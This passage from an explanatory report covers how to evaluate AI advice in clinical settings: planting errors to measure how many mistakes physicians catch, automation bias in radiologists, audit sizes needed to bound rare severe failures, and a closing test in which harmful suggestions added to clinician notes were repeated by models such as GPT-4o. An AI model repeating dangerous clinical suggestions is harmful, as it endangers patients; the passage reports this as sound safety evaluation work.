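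Researchers can also use planted errors to test remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

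The share of planted errors that people catch can be used to estimate how many real errors they miss:

estimated total errors = real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

In the worked example, if people catch 58.8% of planted errors, the estimate is 150 / 0.588 = 255, which is correct. But if the planted errors are too obvious and people catch 90% of them, the estimate is only 167. Litvak points out that nobody knows how well the errors planted in the psychology papers represent those in real papers. An evaluator can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that an audit found in accepted advice.

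The share also depends on who is checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the percentage of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital should therefore test its own staff by planting errors in the advice they see under their normal workload. It should use past or simulated cases, or correct each planted error before it can affect a patient.

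### Rare and severe failures

A tool can have a good average effect and still cause occasional disasters. In the worked example, offering the advice produces 60 more correct decisions per 1,000 cases. If it also caused one failure per 1,000 cases that was 100 times as harmful as an ordinary wrong decision, it would do more harm than good.

Ordinary audits are too small to rule out failures this rare. If auditors check n random cases and find no severe failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean cases, the true rate could still be 1%. Even if the LearnLM reviewers had checked all 3,617 drafts and found nothing harmful, the limit would have been about one harmful draft in 1,200. At that rate, a service that sent a million such drafts a month without supervision could send up to about 830 harmful ones.

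To support a claim that severe failures occur in at most one in 10,000 cases, auditors need to check 30,000 cases and find no severe failures, or 60,000 if they recognise only half of the severe failures they see. Few hospitals can check that many, but they can check more of the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as drug doses for children, and weight the results so that the estimate of the overall error rate remains correct.

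Evaluators can also deliberately give a model dangerous suggestions to see whether it repeats them. Lopez and colleagues added harmful suggestions to the clinician's notes and counted how many each model repeated in at least one of 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that could have killed a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. A hospital can use such a test to choose between models or decide which recommendations need a second check. To estimate how many patients are at risk, it would also need to know how often its own clinicians make suggestions that dangerous.
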